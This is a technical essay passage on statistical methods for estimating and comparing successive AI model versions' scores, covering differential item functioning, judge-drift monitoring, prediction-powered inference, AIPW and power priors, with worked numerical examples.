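When both versions have answered the same prompts, the evaluator can look for prompts whose results changed more or less than the model's overall change explains. Educational testers call this differential item functioning, and originally used it to find questions on which equally able students from different groups had different chances of success. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies it to translated AI tests to find questions whose results differ in one language for reasons other than overall difficulty. For successive model versions, the two groups are the old and new test rounds.

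Let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be the old and new success rates on prompt $i$ over repeated attempts, and let $\Delta$ be the overall change in log-odds. The prompt's own departure from that change is

$$D_i=\log\frac{t_i}{1-t_i}-\log\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}-\Delta.$$

If the new version has doubled the odds of success overall, $\Delta$ is 0.69. Suppose the old version solved a prompt in 25 of 50 attempts. We would expect the new version to solve it in about 33 of 50. If it solves the prompt in only 20, $D_i$ is −1.10, with a standard error of about 0.40 if we treat $\Delta$ as known. The prompt seems to be harder for the new version, even though the model improved overall.

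The overall change also has to be estimated from the prompts, and a group of unusual ones can distort it. For example, suppose a fifth of the prompts leaked into the new version's training data, which raised their log-odds by 3, while those of the others rose by 0.5. The average rise is 1.0, so the clean prompts will look 0.5 harder than they should. Testers deal with this by purification, in which they estimate $\Delta$ from all the prompts, set aside those that depart from it most, re-estimate it from the rest and repeat. They then compare every prompt with the remaining ones, which serve as anchors for the overall change.

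Stronger models must also score higher than weaker ones on a good anchor. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measures this by correlating models' scores on a question with their total scores on all the others. One MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84. For two others it was close to zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. A change in score on questions like those is weak evidence of whether a model has improved.

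Zheng and Yang, who studied how the choice of questions affects rankings of closely matched models, applied a more elaborate version of this method to model families. They modelled the log-odds that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$\eta_{im}+b_i+\delta_{i,f(m)}.$$

$\eta_{im}$ is the part that depends on the model's abilities, with no information about its family, and $b_i$ is how easy the question is. The last term, $\delta$, is what remains for the model's family $f(m)$, such as Llama or Qwen. A question has a large family effect if $\delta$ differs widely between families. The researchers ran three rounds of purification, each time learning the patterns of ability from the current anchors and then re-estimating the family effects for every question.

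They also checked whether these effects were more than noise by dividing the models into two groups with different owners. Between 32% and 39% of the questions in the top fifth for family effects in one group were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. The effects are therefore real, but an evaluator could not reliably use one group of models to identify which individual questions have large effects.

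Zheng and Yang then asked two language models to compare 250 pairs of questions. One question in each pair had a large family effect, but the models were not told which. None of the ten yes-or-no content features Zheng and Yang had specified met their criteria for explaining the difference. An evaluator may therefore find that a prompt behaves differently without learning why.

Their method needs far more models than most organisations have, as the study used between 1,823 and 5,000 per test. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* notes that psychometric modelling is generally infeasible for someone tracking a single custom model. Repeated answers can partly make up for this, because they give a success rate for each prompt and version. But results from two versions aren't enough to separate different abilities. If the new version is better only at code, every coding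 prompt will look easier than the overall change explains, though nothing is wrong with those prompts. The evaluator should look at changes by topic before discarding any prompts.

More fundamentally, these tests detect only changes in difficulty that differ between prompts. If every prompt becomes easier or harder by the same amount in log-odds, $\Delta$ absorbs the whole shift, which then looks like a change in ability.

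### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of US students to track attainment, had a problem of this kind in 1986. Its reading results showed steep falls since 1984 for 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight improvement for 13-year-olds. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out an effect from changes in the assessment process, but they could not estimate its size from existing data.

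*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel of 15 experts also investigated the anomaly. Students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had answered more background questions. Scores had also become more spread out, and the panel suspected that the changes had hurt weaker readers. The panel also said the 1984 scores may have been unusually high because more 17-year-olds had dropped out of school.

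One panelist, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, disagreed, arguing that the decline was real and that the move away from phonics might have hurt low-achieving 9-year-olds. Edward Haertel, the chairman, thought that curricula could not change fast enough to explain such a large decline. The panelists could not settle the dispute with the 1986 data, because both the students and the test procedure had changed since 1984.

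NAEP tested students again in 1988 to find out whether the 1986 results were genuine. The resulting report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), concluded that reading had declined only slightly in 1986 and had recovered by 1988, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). The larger falls in scores probably arose because the assessors had asked the 1984 questions in a different context. The report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Officials still considered the 1986 results poorly understood and left them out of the published trend.

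Even with identical prompts, an AI evaluator can make the same mistake by changing the system prompt, the available tools or the limit on answer length. The remedy is to run the old and new procedures side by side, as NAEP did when it updated its long-term reading and mathematics tests in 2004. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) reports that the two sets of results differed by only a few points and that the parallel data preserved the trend line.

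Evaluators of AI models can rerun the old version under the current procedure if it is still available, whereas NAEP could not give the 1986 test to the students of 1984. If the old version scored 80% originally and now scores 76% on the same prompts, any difference beyond chance comes from the procedure. Rerunning the old version can catch a uniform shift that tests of individual prompts would miss. It doesn't show whether the prompts leaked into the new version's training data; checking for that requires testing both versions on fresh prompts.

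### Checking whether the judge has changed

An AI judge may change between rounds of evaluation because its developer updates the model without notice or someone edits its instructions. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tests for this by having the current judge rescore a frozen set of outputs that people have already labelled, then checking whether the gap between its scores and the human labels has changed. Because the outputs are fixed, a change in the product being evaluated can't affect the result.

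Li designed the method for continuous monitoring. At regular intervals, the judge re-scores an output drawn at random from the frozen set. Let $g_i$ be the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $g_0$ be the original judge's average on the whole set. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each re-scored output by

$$1+\lambda_i(g_0-g_i).$$

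The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier results. This bet gains if the judge becomes harsher, and a second bet with the opposite sign gains if the judge becomes more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, each multiplier averages 1, so no betting strategy can gain on average.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 by luck is at most 1%. With five scoring criteria and two directions, there are ten bets, so an alarm threshold of 100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. This holds however long the monitoring lasts and however often someone looks at the results. Suppose $g_0$ is 0.50 and every new $g_i$ is 0.40, which means the judge's scores have fallen by 0.20. A bet of 0.5 then multiplies the stake by 1.05 each time, and the stake reaches 100 after 95 outputs.

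Repeating an ordinary significance test as data arrive makes a false alarm more likely. Li ran a z-test at the 5% level after every new observation, on streams in which the judge never changed. The test raised false alarms in 75% of the streams of assistant replies and 67% of the streams of summaries, compared with 3% of each for the betting method.

To test the method on a real update, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge partway through each stream. The new judge gave higher average scores on eight of the nine criteria, but by no more than 0.072. When Li kept 200 frozen outputs and re-scored one for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs with assistant replies and 50 of 60 with summaries, after a median delay of about 500 to 550 items. Another comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of 97% for assistant replies, probably because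 it excludes alarms before the change. With only 50 frozen outputs and one re-scored for every 20 items, the method detected the change in 7% of runs.

A harsher judge is a bigger problem, because the product's scores fall and the team may blame the product. Li's rule compares two alarms, one for the product's scores and one for the frozen set. It blames the judge if the frozen set's alarm comes first or follows within a fixed number of items. To test it, Li told the same judge to score more strictly. With a window of 300 items, the rule blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs with assistant replies and all 120 with summaries. (The abstract gives the second figure as 240 of 240, but the results table contains 120 runs.)

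In half of these runs the product had also got worse, but the rule does not show this because it flags only the judge when both alarms go off within the window. A team that gets this result still has to recalibrate the judge and examine the product again.

A simpler test for an organisation that evaluates only at each release is to re-score the whole frozen set once and compare each score with the original judge's score for the same output. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average change of 0.05 over 200 outputs is 3.5 standard errors from zero.

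A judge that scores the frozen set as before may still be less accurate on a new version's outputs. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the study of AI judges and successive coding agents, found that unchanged judges accepted more failed fixes from stronger agents. A frozen set of older fixes would not have revealed this, so the evaluator also needs human labels for some of the new version's outputs. Li adds that people's standards may change too, so the frozen labels need occasional updating.

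### Backtesting the whole procedure

A backtest checks the whole argument for using old data, while each of the tests above checks only one part. The evaluator hides the labels from the last completed round, predicts that round's average using only earlier rounds and whatever data from that round the method would normally have, and compares the prediction with the actual average. The evaluator can repeat this on earlier releases. The backtest has to use the procedure planned for the new version, including how it chooses features, because adjusting the procedure after seeing the answers would make it look more accurate than it is.

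The known answer, the hidden round's average, is itself only an estimate. If the success rate is 80% and the round has 500 labels, that average has a standard error of 1.8 points. If a method typically misses such averages by 3 points, its own error is about 2.4 points, assuming the two errors are independent.

The evaluator should also compare the method with simpler alternatives, such as assuming no change or labelling a small random sample. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, for example, assuming no change was nearly as accurate as replaying old conversations.

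Few organisations have enough releases to estimate a method's error precisely. Suppose a method's root mean squared error over three backtests is 2 points. Even if the errors are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the true error could be as high as 5.8 points at 95% confidence. The next release may also be unlike the previous ones, and a method that works only when little changes could pass several backtests and then fail on it.

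### Running many tests

An evaluator who compares 40 independent features at the 5% level has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. This controls false alarms but makes an already weak test nearly useless. With 300 and 800 prompts, the chance of detecting a break-even shift in a given feature falls from 10% to about 0.5%. With equivalence tests, almost no evaluation will pass on all 40 independent features, even if nothing has shifted and each feature has an 80% chance of passing.

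A better check combines the features into one prediction of the outcome, fitted to the labelled data, and compares the average prediction in the two rounds. Large shifts in features that don't affect the outcome then barely change the average, while several small shifts that move the prediction in the same direction can add up. This comparison still misses changes in unrecorded features, so the evaluator also needs the labelled sample.

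Testing prompts individually requires even more tests. A thousand tests at the 5% level would flag about 50 prompts even if none had changed. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 prompts raises the threshold to about 4.1 standard errors. The prompt whose success rate fell from 25 in 50 to 20 in 50 was only 2.7 standard errors from its expected change, so it would not be flagged. An evaluator who wants a list of prompts to inspect can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged prompts.

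### Using the past only if it passes

Using old data only when a test finds no drift, as many evaluators would, can be less accurate than never using the old data. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points for 300 current and 800 historical prompts, an outcome variance of 0.16 and a correlation of 0.6 between outcome and feature. In the last column, the evaluator anchors to the past average unless an ordinary test at the 5% level detects a shift.

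| True shift (standard deviations) | Never anchor | Always anchor | Anchor if the test finds no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.046 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.15 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The test prevents the worst errors because it nearly always detects a shift of 0.3. It often misses shifts of 0.1 to 0.2, which are large enough to cause damaging errors. When the shift is 0.1, the test misses it in 69% of rounds. In those rounds, the usual 95% confidence interval for the anchored estimate contains the true value only about 82% of the time, because its formula assumes no shift.

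Publishing both estimates would at least show readers how much the result depends on the old data. Gradually reducing the weight on the old data as evidence of drift grows would avoid an abrupt switch between the two estimates. The evaluator could also require an equivalence test before anchoring. With only 800 historical prompts and a tolerance of 0.05, that test could never pass, so the evaluator would always use the plain average. That would give up at most 0.3 points of accuracy, and the error would stay at 2.3 points however far the prompts had drifted.

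## Estimators that limit the damage when the past no longer applies

Tests for change can miss shifts large enough to spoil an estimate, so it is safer to use a method that stays correct on average even if past results no longer apply. Such methods take the level of the estimate from current labels and use old data only to reduce noise.

### Taking the feature average from current prompts

An organisation with plenty of unlabelled current prompts does not need a past average as its anchor. Suppose it collected 5,000 prompts this month and an expert labelled the new version's outputs for a random 300 of them. The evaluator measures the length of all 5,000 and calculates

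$$\hat\theta=\bar Y-c\,(\bar X_{\text{labelled}}-\bar X_{\text{all current}}).$$

Random sampling makes the difference in brackets zero on average, as it does with an archive, even if prompts have changed since the last round. With an outcome variance of 0.16 and a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls from 2.31 points to 1.88. Anchoring to the 800 old prompts gave a standard error of 2.03 points at best, and only if nothing had drifted.

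The same approach works for a score on the outputs, but the evaluator then has to run the new version on all 5,000 prompts. In HERO's defect study, for example, averaging GPT-5's verdicts over extra objects from the newer version would avoid the bias that the older version's average can introduce.

Once current prompts provide the average, the old prompts are useful mainly because their labels show which kinds of prompts tend to succeed.

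### Correcting old predictions with current labels

Let $f(x)$ be the success rate that past rounds predict for a prompt with features $x$. Whatever the rule $f$ is, the true average outcome equals the average prediction plus the average residual:

$$E[Y]=E[f(X)]+E[Y-f(X)].$$

The evaluator can calculate the predictions for all $M$ current prompts without labelling any of them. The residuals need labels, so the evaluator estimates their average from a random sample of $n$ prompts:

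$$\hat\theta=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}f(X_i)+\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\bigl(Y_i-f(X_i)\bigr).$$

Over all possible random samples, the second term averages to the mean residual of all $M$ prompts, so adding the two terms cancels $f$ and leaves the mean outcome. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same argument for a wider class of estimates and also relies on simple random labelling. The rule must not depend on the current labels. A rule learned entirely from an earlier round meets this condition.

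In the example with short and long prompts, the old success rates were 90% and 50%. Applying them to the new 50/50 mix gives an estimate of 70%, but the new version succeeds 76% of the time. Suppose 55% of the prompts in the labelled sample are short. At the new version's true rates of 92% and 60%, the sample average would be 77.6%. The old rates give 72% for the same sample, so the average residual is 5.6 points, and adding it to 70% gives a corrected estimate of 75.6%. The correction makes up for the improvement in the model and for most of the effect of an easy sample.

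The standard error of the estimated average over the $M$ prompts is $\sqrt{(\sigma_r^2/n)(1-n/M)}$, where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the residuals. The table compares four prediction rules, with $n = 300$ labels and $M = 5{,}000$ prompts.

| Predicted success, short / long | Average prediction | Average correction | Average estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% / 60% (the true rates) | 76% | 0 | 76% | 2.22 |
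| 90% / 50% (the old rates) | 70% | +6 | 76% | 2.23 |
| 99% / 99% | 99% | −23 | 76% | 2.39 |
| 50% / 90% (the old rates, swapped by mistake) | 70% | +6 | 76% | 3.00 |

A plain average of the 300 labels also has a standard error of 2.39 points. Predicting 99% for every prompt is badly wrong but doesn't increase the standard error, because moving every prediction by the same amount does not change the spread of the residuals. Swapping the two rates reduces precision as much as losing about 105 of the 300 labels, but the estimate is still right on average. The gain from a good rule is smaller here. Using the old rates adds as much precision as about 42 extra labels, since length explains only part of why prompts fail.

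### Prediction-powered inference and AIPW

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) methods combine predictions for many unlabelled items with a correction from a few labelled ones. The basic PPI estimate of an average is the residual correction above, but with the predictions averaged only over the unlabelled items. *CollabEval* (2026), which applies PPI to model evaluation, describes the predictions as a control variate that reduces variance without adding bias.

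Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) is an older and more general method. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, trace it to work on missing data by Robins and colleagues in 1994 and show that the original PPI estimate is a special case. Let $R_i$ be 1 if someone labelled prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability of labelling it. The AIPW estimate is

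$$\hat\theta=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[f(X_i)+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\bigl(Y_i-f(X_i)\bigr)\right].$$

If every prompt has the same chance of being labelled, $\pi_i$ is $n/M$ and the formula becomes the residual correction. AIPW also allows unequal chances. Suppose an expert labels a random 200 of the 2,500 long prompts and 100 of the 2,500 short ones. Each long prompt's residual then counts for 12.5 prompts and each short one's for 25. If the average residual is 10 points for long prompts and 2 for short ones, the correction is again 6 points. Without the weights it would be 7.3 points, because the labelled sample contains too many long prompts.

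*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that estimators of this kind are "doubly robust". They approach the right answer as the sample grows if either the predictions or the labelling probabilities are correct. An evaluator who chooses the probabilities in advance knows them exactly, so the estimate still approaches the right answer when the predictions are as wrong as in the swapped example.

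An AI judge or a crowd worker can also supply the predictions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) subtracts a judge's average error on expert-labelled items from its average verdict, without modelling its sensitivity and specificity. Labeler B, whose specificity had fallen to 85%, answered yes for 22% of objects when 20% had defects. Correcting the 22% with B's old error rates gave an estimate of 30%. Subtracting B's average error of 2 percentage points on current objects instead gives 20% on average.

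A poor judge can still make the estimate noisier than the expert labels alone. With 300 expert labels and a very large number of verdicts from B, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.71 points, compared with 2.31 for the expert labels alone.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this problem with a weight $\lambda$ on the predictions:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}}-\bar f_{\text{labelled}}).$$

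Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the full correction, and setting it to 0 gives the plain average. The best $\lambda$ is the coefficient used when rerunning part of an archive, with the predictions in place of the old scores. If the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes, $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero and the predictions barely affect the estimate. For labeler B, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.33, which lowers the standard error to 2.17 points. Estimating $\lambda$ from a small sample adds some noise and bias, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than for a fixed $\lambda$.

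A single weight can't correct every distortion. For example, an old rule might rank prompts correctly but overstate success mainly on the hard ones. Van der Laan and van der Laan list drift over time among the causes of such errors and recommend recalibrating the predictions on the labelled sample. Their preferred method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never decreases, so it never reverses the order of two prompts.

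Predictions can also come from earlier models' scores, as in *HoloCosm* (2026), which uses their average on each question. If several new models answer the same subset of questions, they all receive the same correction, which improves their estimated scores but leaves the differences between them unchanged. The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the subset is chosen at random, which *HoloCosm* does not do.

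Correction does more to prevent large errors than to make estimates more precise. In the replays that predicted strong models from weak ones, AIPW was slightly more accurate than a random sample, while regression was far less accurate. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) provides similar evidence. It predicted the benchmark scores of 27 models using only models released earlier and up to ten scores from the new model. A few scores from the new model improved predictions more than adding more old models did.

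### Separating gains from sampling and from estimation

An evaluator who has predictions can also use them to decide which outputs to label. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much correction adds once the outputs have been chosen this way. The data were human preferences from AlpacaFarm (648 pairs of replies), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017), and judgements on whether 19 question-answering systems supported their answers with evidence. Each system answered the same 1,000 questions. The researchers hid the human labels, revealed about a quarter of them and compared the estimates from those labels with the average of all the labels.

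Their reference method was stratified sampling. They sorted the items into ten bins by an automatic score, labelled the same share of each bin at random and weighted each bin's average by the bin's size. Across eight comparisons on the preference data, this reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling that ignored the scores. Correction without the bins reduced it by 5% to 38%.

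The gains from stratification and linear correction were not additive. After stratification, the best possible linear correction removed only another 1.00% to 5.27% of the mean squared error, and finding that correction required all the human labels. When Liu and colleagues fitted a regularised correction from the revealed labels, it slightly increased the error on all the preference comparisons. On the 19 question-answering systems, the change in error ranged from a 2.5% reduction to a 0.4% increase.

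With the short and long prompts, labelling 150 of each removes the noise from drawing too many of one kind. Within each group the old rates predict the same value for every prompt, so using them as well would not reduce the error further. The standard error is 2.22 points, the same as with the ideal prediction rule. An organisation could therefore sort current prompts into bins by the success rate its past data predict, and label an equal share of each bin. If the old predictions are wrong, it loses the gain in precision but the estimate stays unbiased.

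Liu and colleagues also tried labelling more items where the automatic scores suggested that human verdicts would vary. This lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scores implied that human verdicts on a group of answers would hardly vary, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. Old labels could cause the same problem if a new version failed on prompts that its predecessor had always handled well.

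More accurate scores did not always lead to better choices either. With 250 labels per system, the uneven allocation identified the best system in 97.21% of trials, compared with 99.07% for equal shares. An organisation choosing between versions should test how often its sampling plan identifies the best one, as well as how accurately it estimates each version's score.

The automatic scores in this study came from judges that had seen the current outputs, and Liu and colleagues did not test predictions from earlier rounds. Old predictions would probably be less informative, so a correction based on them would help even less. I would start with stratified sampling and add a correction only if it helps on past rounds.

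### Discounting the past when no correction is unbiased

Residual correction makes no use of the old overall success rate. If an organisation knows only that the old version succeeded 80% of the time, $f(x)$ is 80% for every prompt. The average residual is then the current average minus 80%, so adding it to 80% gives the current average. An evaluator with 100 current labels might want to use the 80% anyway, because the new version may not be very different. Doing so introduces bias if the rate has changed, and the only evidence of a change is the same 100 labels.

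Medical statisticians face this choice when they use historical controls, patients who received the standard treatment in earlier trials. According to *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, Pocock discussed the practice in an early and influential paper. Historical controls can reduce the number of patients a trial needs, but they can bias the result if they differ from current patients.

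A power prior reduces the influence of the old data by raising their likelihood to a power $a_0$ between 0 and 1. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* defines it as

$$\pi(\theta\mid D_0,a_0)\propto L(\theta\mid D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta),$$

where $D_0$ is the old data, $L$ is their likelihood and $\pi_0$ is the prior before seeing them. At 0 the old data have no influence, and at 1 they count as much as current data. For a success rate, each old label counts as a fraction $a_0$ of a new one. If the initial prior has negligible weight, the estimate is

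$$\hat\theta=(1-w)\,\bar Y_{\text{now}}+w\,\bar Y_{\text{past}},\qquad w=\frac{a_0n_0}{n+a_0n_0},$$

with $n_0$ old labels and $n$ new ones. Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, show that many borrowing methods reduce to such a weight. The bias is $w$ times the difference between the past and current rates.

In test-then-pool, the analyst pools the past and current outcomes if their rates do not differ significantly, and discards the past outcomes if they do. This is the same all-or-nothing choice as anchoring only when a test finds no shift.

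Suppose the old version has a true success rate of 80% and 400 labels, and the new version has 100 labels. The table gives the results in percentage points if the new version's true rate is 70%. Its last column gives the total error if the new version's true rate is also 80%. Test-then-pool uses a 5% significance level.

| Method | Weight on the past | Bias at 70% | Total error at 70% | Total error at 80% |
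|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current labels only | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Power prior, $a_0$ = 0.1 | 29% | +2.9 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Power prior, $a_0$ = 0.25 | 50% | +5.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Power prior, $a_0$ = 0.5 | 67% | +6.7 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Full pooling | 80% | +8.0 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Test-then-pool | 80% or 0 | +2.3 | 6.7 | 2.6 |

Test-then-pool has a small average bias because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The test misses the ten-point fall 48% of the time, and the pooled estimate then averages 78%. In the 52% of cases where the test detects the fall, the estimate averages about 67%, because detection is more likely when the current sample is unusually low. In this example, counting each old label as a tenth of a new one does better than test-then-pool and has a slightly lower total error than ignoring the past.

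That advantage depends on the size of the change. If the new version's rate were 60%, the power prior with $a_0$ = 0.1 would have a bias of 5.7 points. Test-then-pool would have a bias of about 0.2 points, because it would nearly always discard the old data. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* reports a similar pattern for false positives, meaning trials that find a treatment effective when it is not. As the gap between old and new controls grows, the false positive rate approaches 100% with some other methods, but test-then-pool limits the increase.

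In simulations from *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes*, pooling old and new data increased the chance of detecting a real effect by 11.2% when the trials agreed. When they differed, the false positive rate was between 7.2% and 42.2% instead of the intended 5%. A modified power prior, which discounts the old data according to how well they agree with the new, did much to limit this error when the differences were moderate or large, but the rate was still between 7.8% and 10.4%.

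Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) argue in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that borrowing typically can't make a trial more powerful if the false positive rate must stay strictly controlled. Kimura and Tamano respond by asking the analyst to limit how far the old and new populations can differ. Their test then allows for the largest bias possible within that limit. An analyst might choose a limit of 8 points because that was the average change between model generations in the audit by Fan and colleagues. With a weight of 50%, the test would then allow for a bias of 4 points, which is too small for the example, where the fall is 10 points and the bias is 5.

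Borrowing is also riskier for a new model version than for a clinical control group, because control groups usually receive the same standard treatment in the old and new trials.

### Estimating a new model's score without current human labels

Residual correction is impossible if nobody has labelled any of the new version's outputs. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case, ANCHOR. It learns from past comparisons how AI judges differ from people, then uses the judges' verdicts on a new model to estimate where people would rank it.

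For each judge, ANCHOR assumes that the log-odds of preferring model $i$'s reply to model $j$'s are

$$c\,(\theta_i-\theta_j)+h(x_i,x_j).$$

The $\theta$ values are the models' scores on the human scale, $c$ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in those scores, and $h$ is its bias towards features such as length. Suppose a judge prefers a new model's replies 60% of the time, or log-odds of 0.41. If $c$ is 0.5 and length bias adds 0.2 to the log-odds, the difference on the human scale is (0.41 − 0.2)/0.5, or about 0.42. People should then also prefer the new model about 60% of the time. Ignoring the length bias would give 69%.

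The method allows the features of replies to change, provided the old data cover the kinds of replies the new model gives. It estimated scores with less error than the other methods Zhou and colleagues compared on Chatbot Arena data. But it assumes that $c$ and $h$ are the same for the new model. The AI judges in Li's study of coding agents would probably break this assumption, because their error rates varied with the agent.

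### What no correction can repair

Residual correction fails if the labelled prompts are not a random sample and the evaluator does not know the labelling probabilities. In the example, if an expert labelled only long prompts, the average residual would be 10 points and the estimate would be 80% instead of 76%. AIPW could not fix this because short prompts had no chance of being labelled. A similar bias arises when experts skip outputs that are hard to judge, and the recorded features may not reveal it.

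Small samples can also make the usual confidence intervals too narrow, even when the estimate is unbiased. Liu and colleagues found that, with 100 labels, a nominal 95% interval for one system contained the true value only 85.53% of the time. Some designs left two labels in most bins, too few for a stable estimate of the variance.

Rare failures make this worse. If a new version misbehaves in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 100 will contain no misbehaviour 37% of the time. The estimated rate and its standard error are then both zero. If the old data predict 1% for every conversation, residual correction also gives zero for both. An exact binomial interval, which doesn't use the normal approximation, runs from zero to 3.6%.

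Every method here also takes the current prompts as given, so none can estimate how the new version performs on work that users have moved to another product unless the evaluator also collects prompts from that product.

The choice of method depends mainly on which current data the organisation has:

| Available data | Method | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Random current labels and many unlabelled current prompts | Feature average from current prompts | The prompts represent current use |
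| The same, plus labels from past rounds | Stratified sampling by old predictions, or residual correction with a tuned weight | The prompts represent current use |
| Current labels chosen with unequal chances | AIPW | Every prompt had a known chance of a label above zero |
| A few random current labels and an old success rate | Power prior or test-then-pool | The rate has changed little, or for test-then-pool, enough to detect |
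| AI verdicts on the new version and past human labels | ANCHOR | The judges treat the new version's outputs as they treated old ones |
| Unlabelled current prompts and past labels | Old success rates applied to the new mix | The relationship between prompts and outcomes is unchanged |
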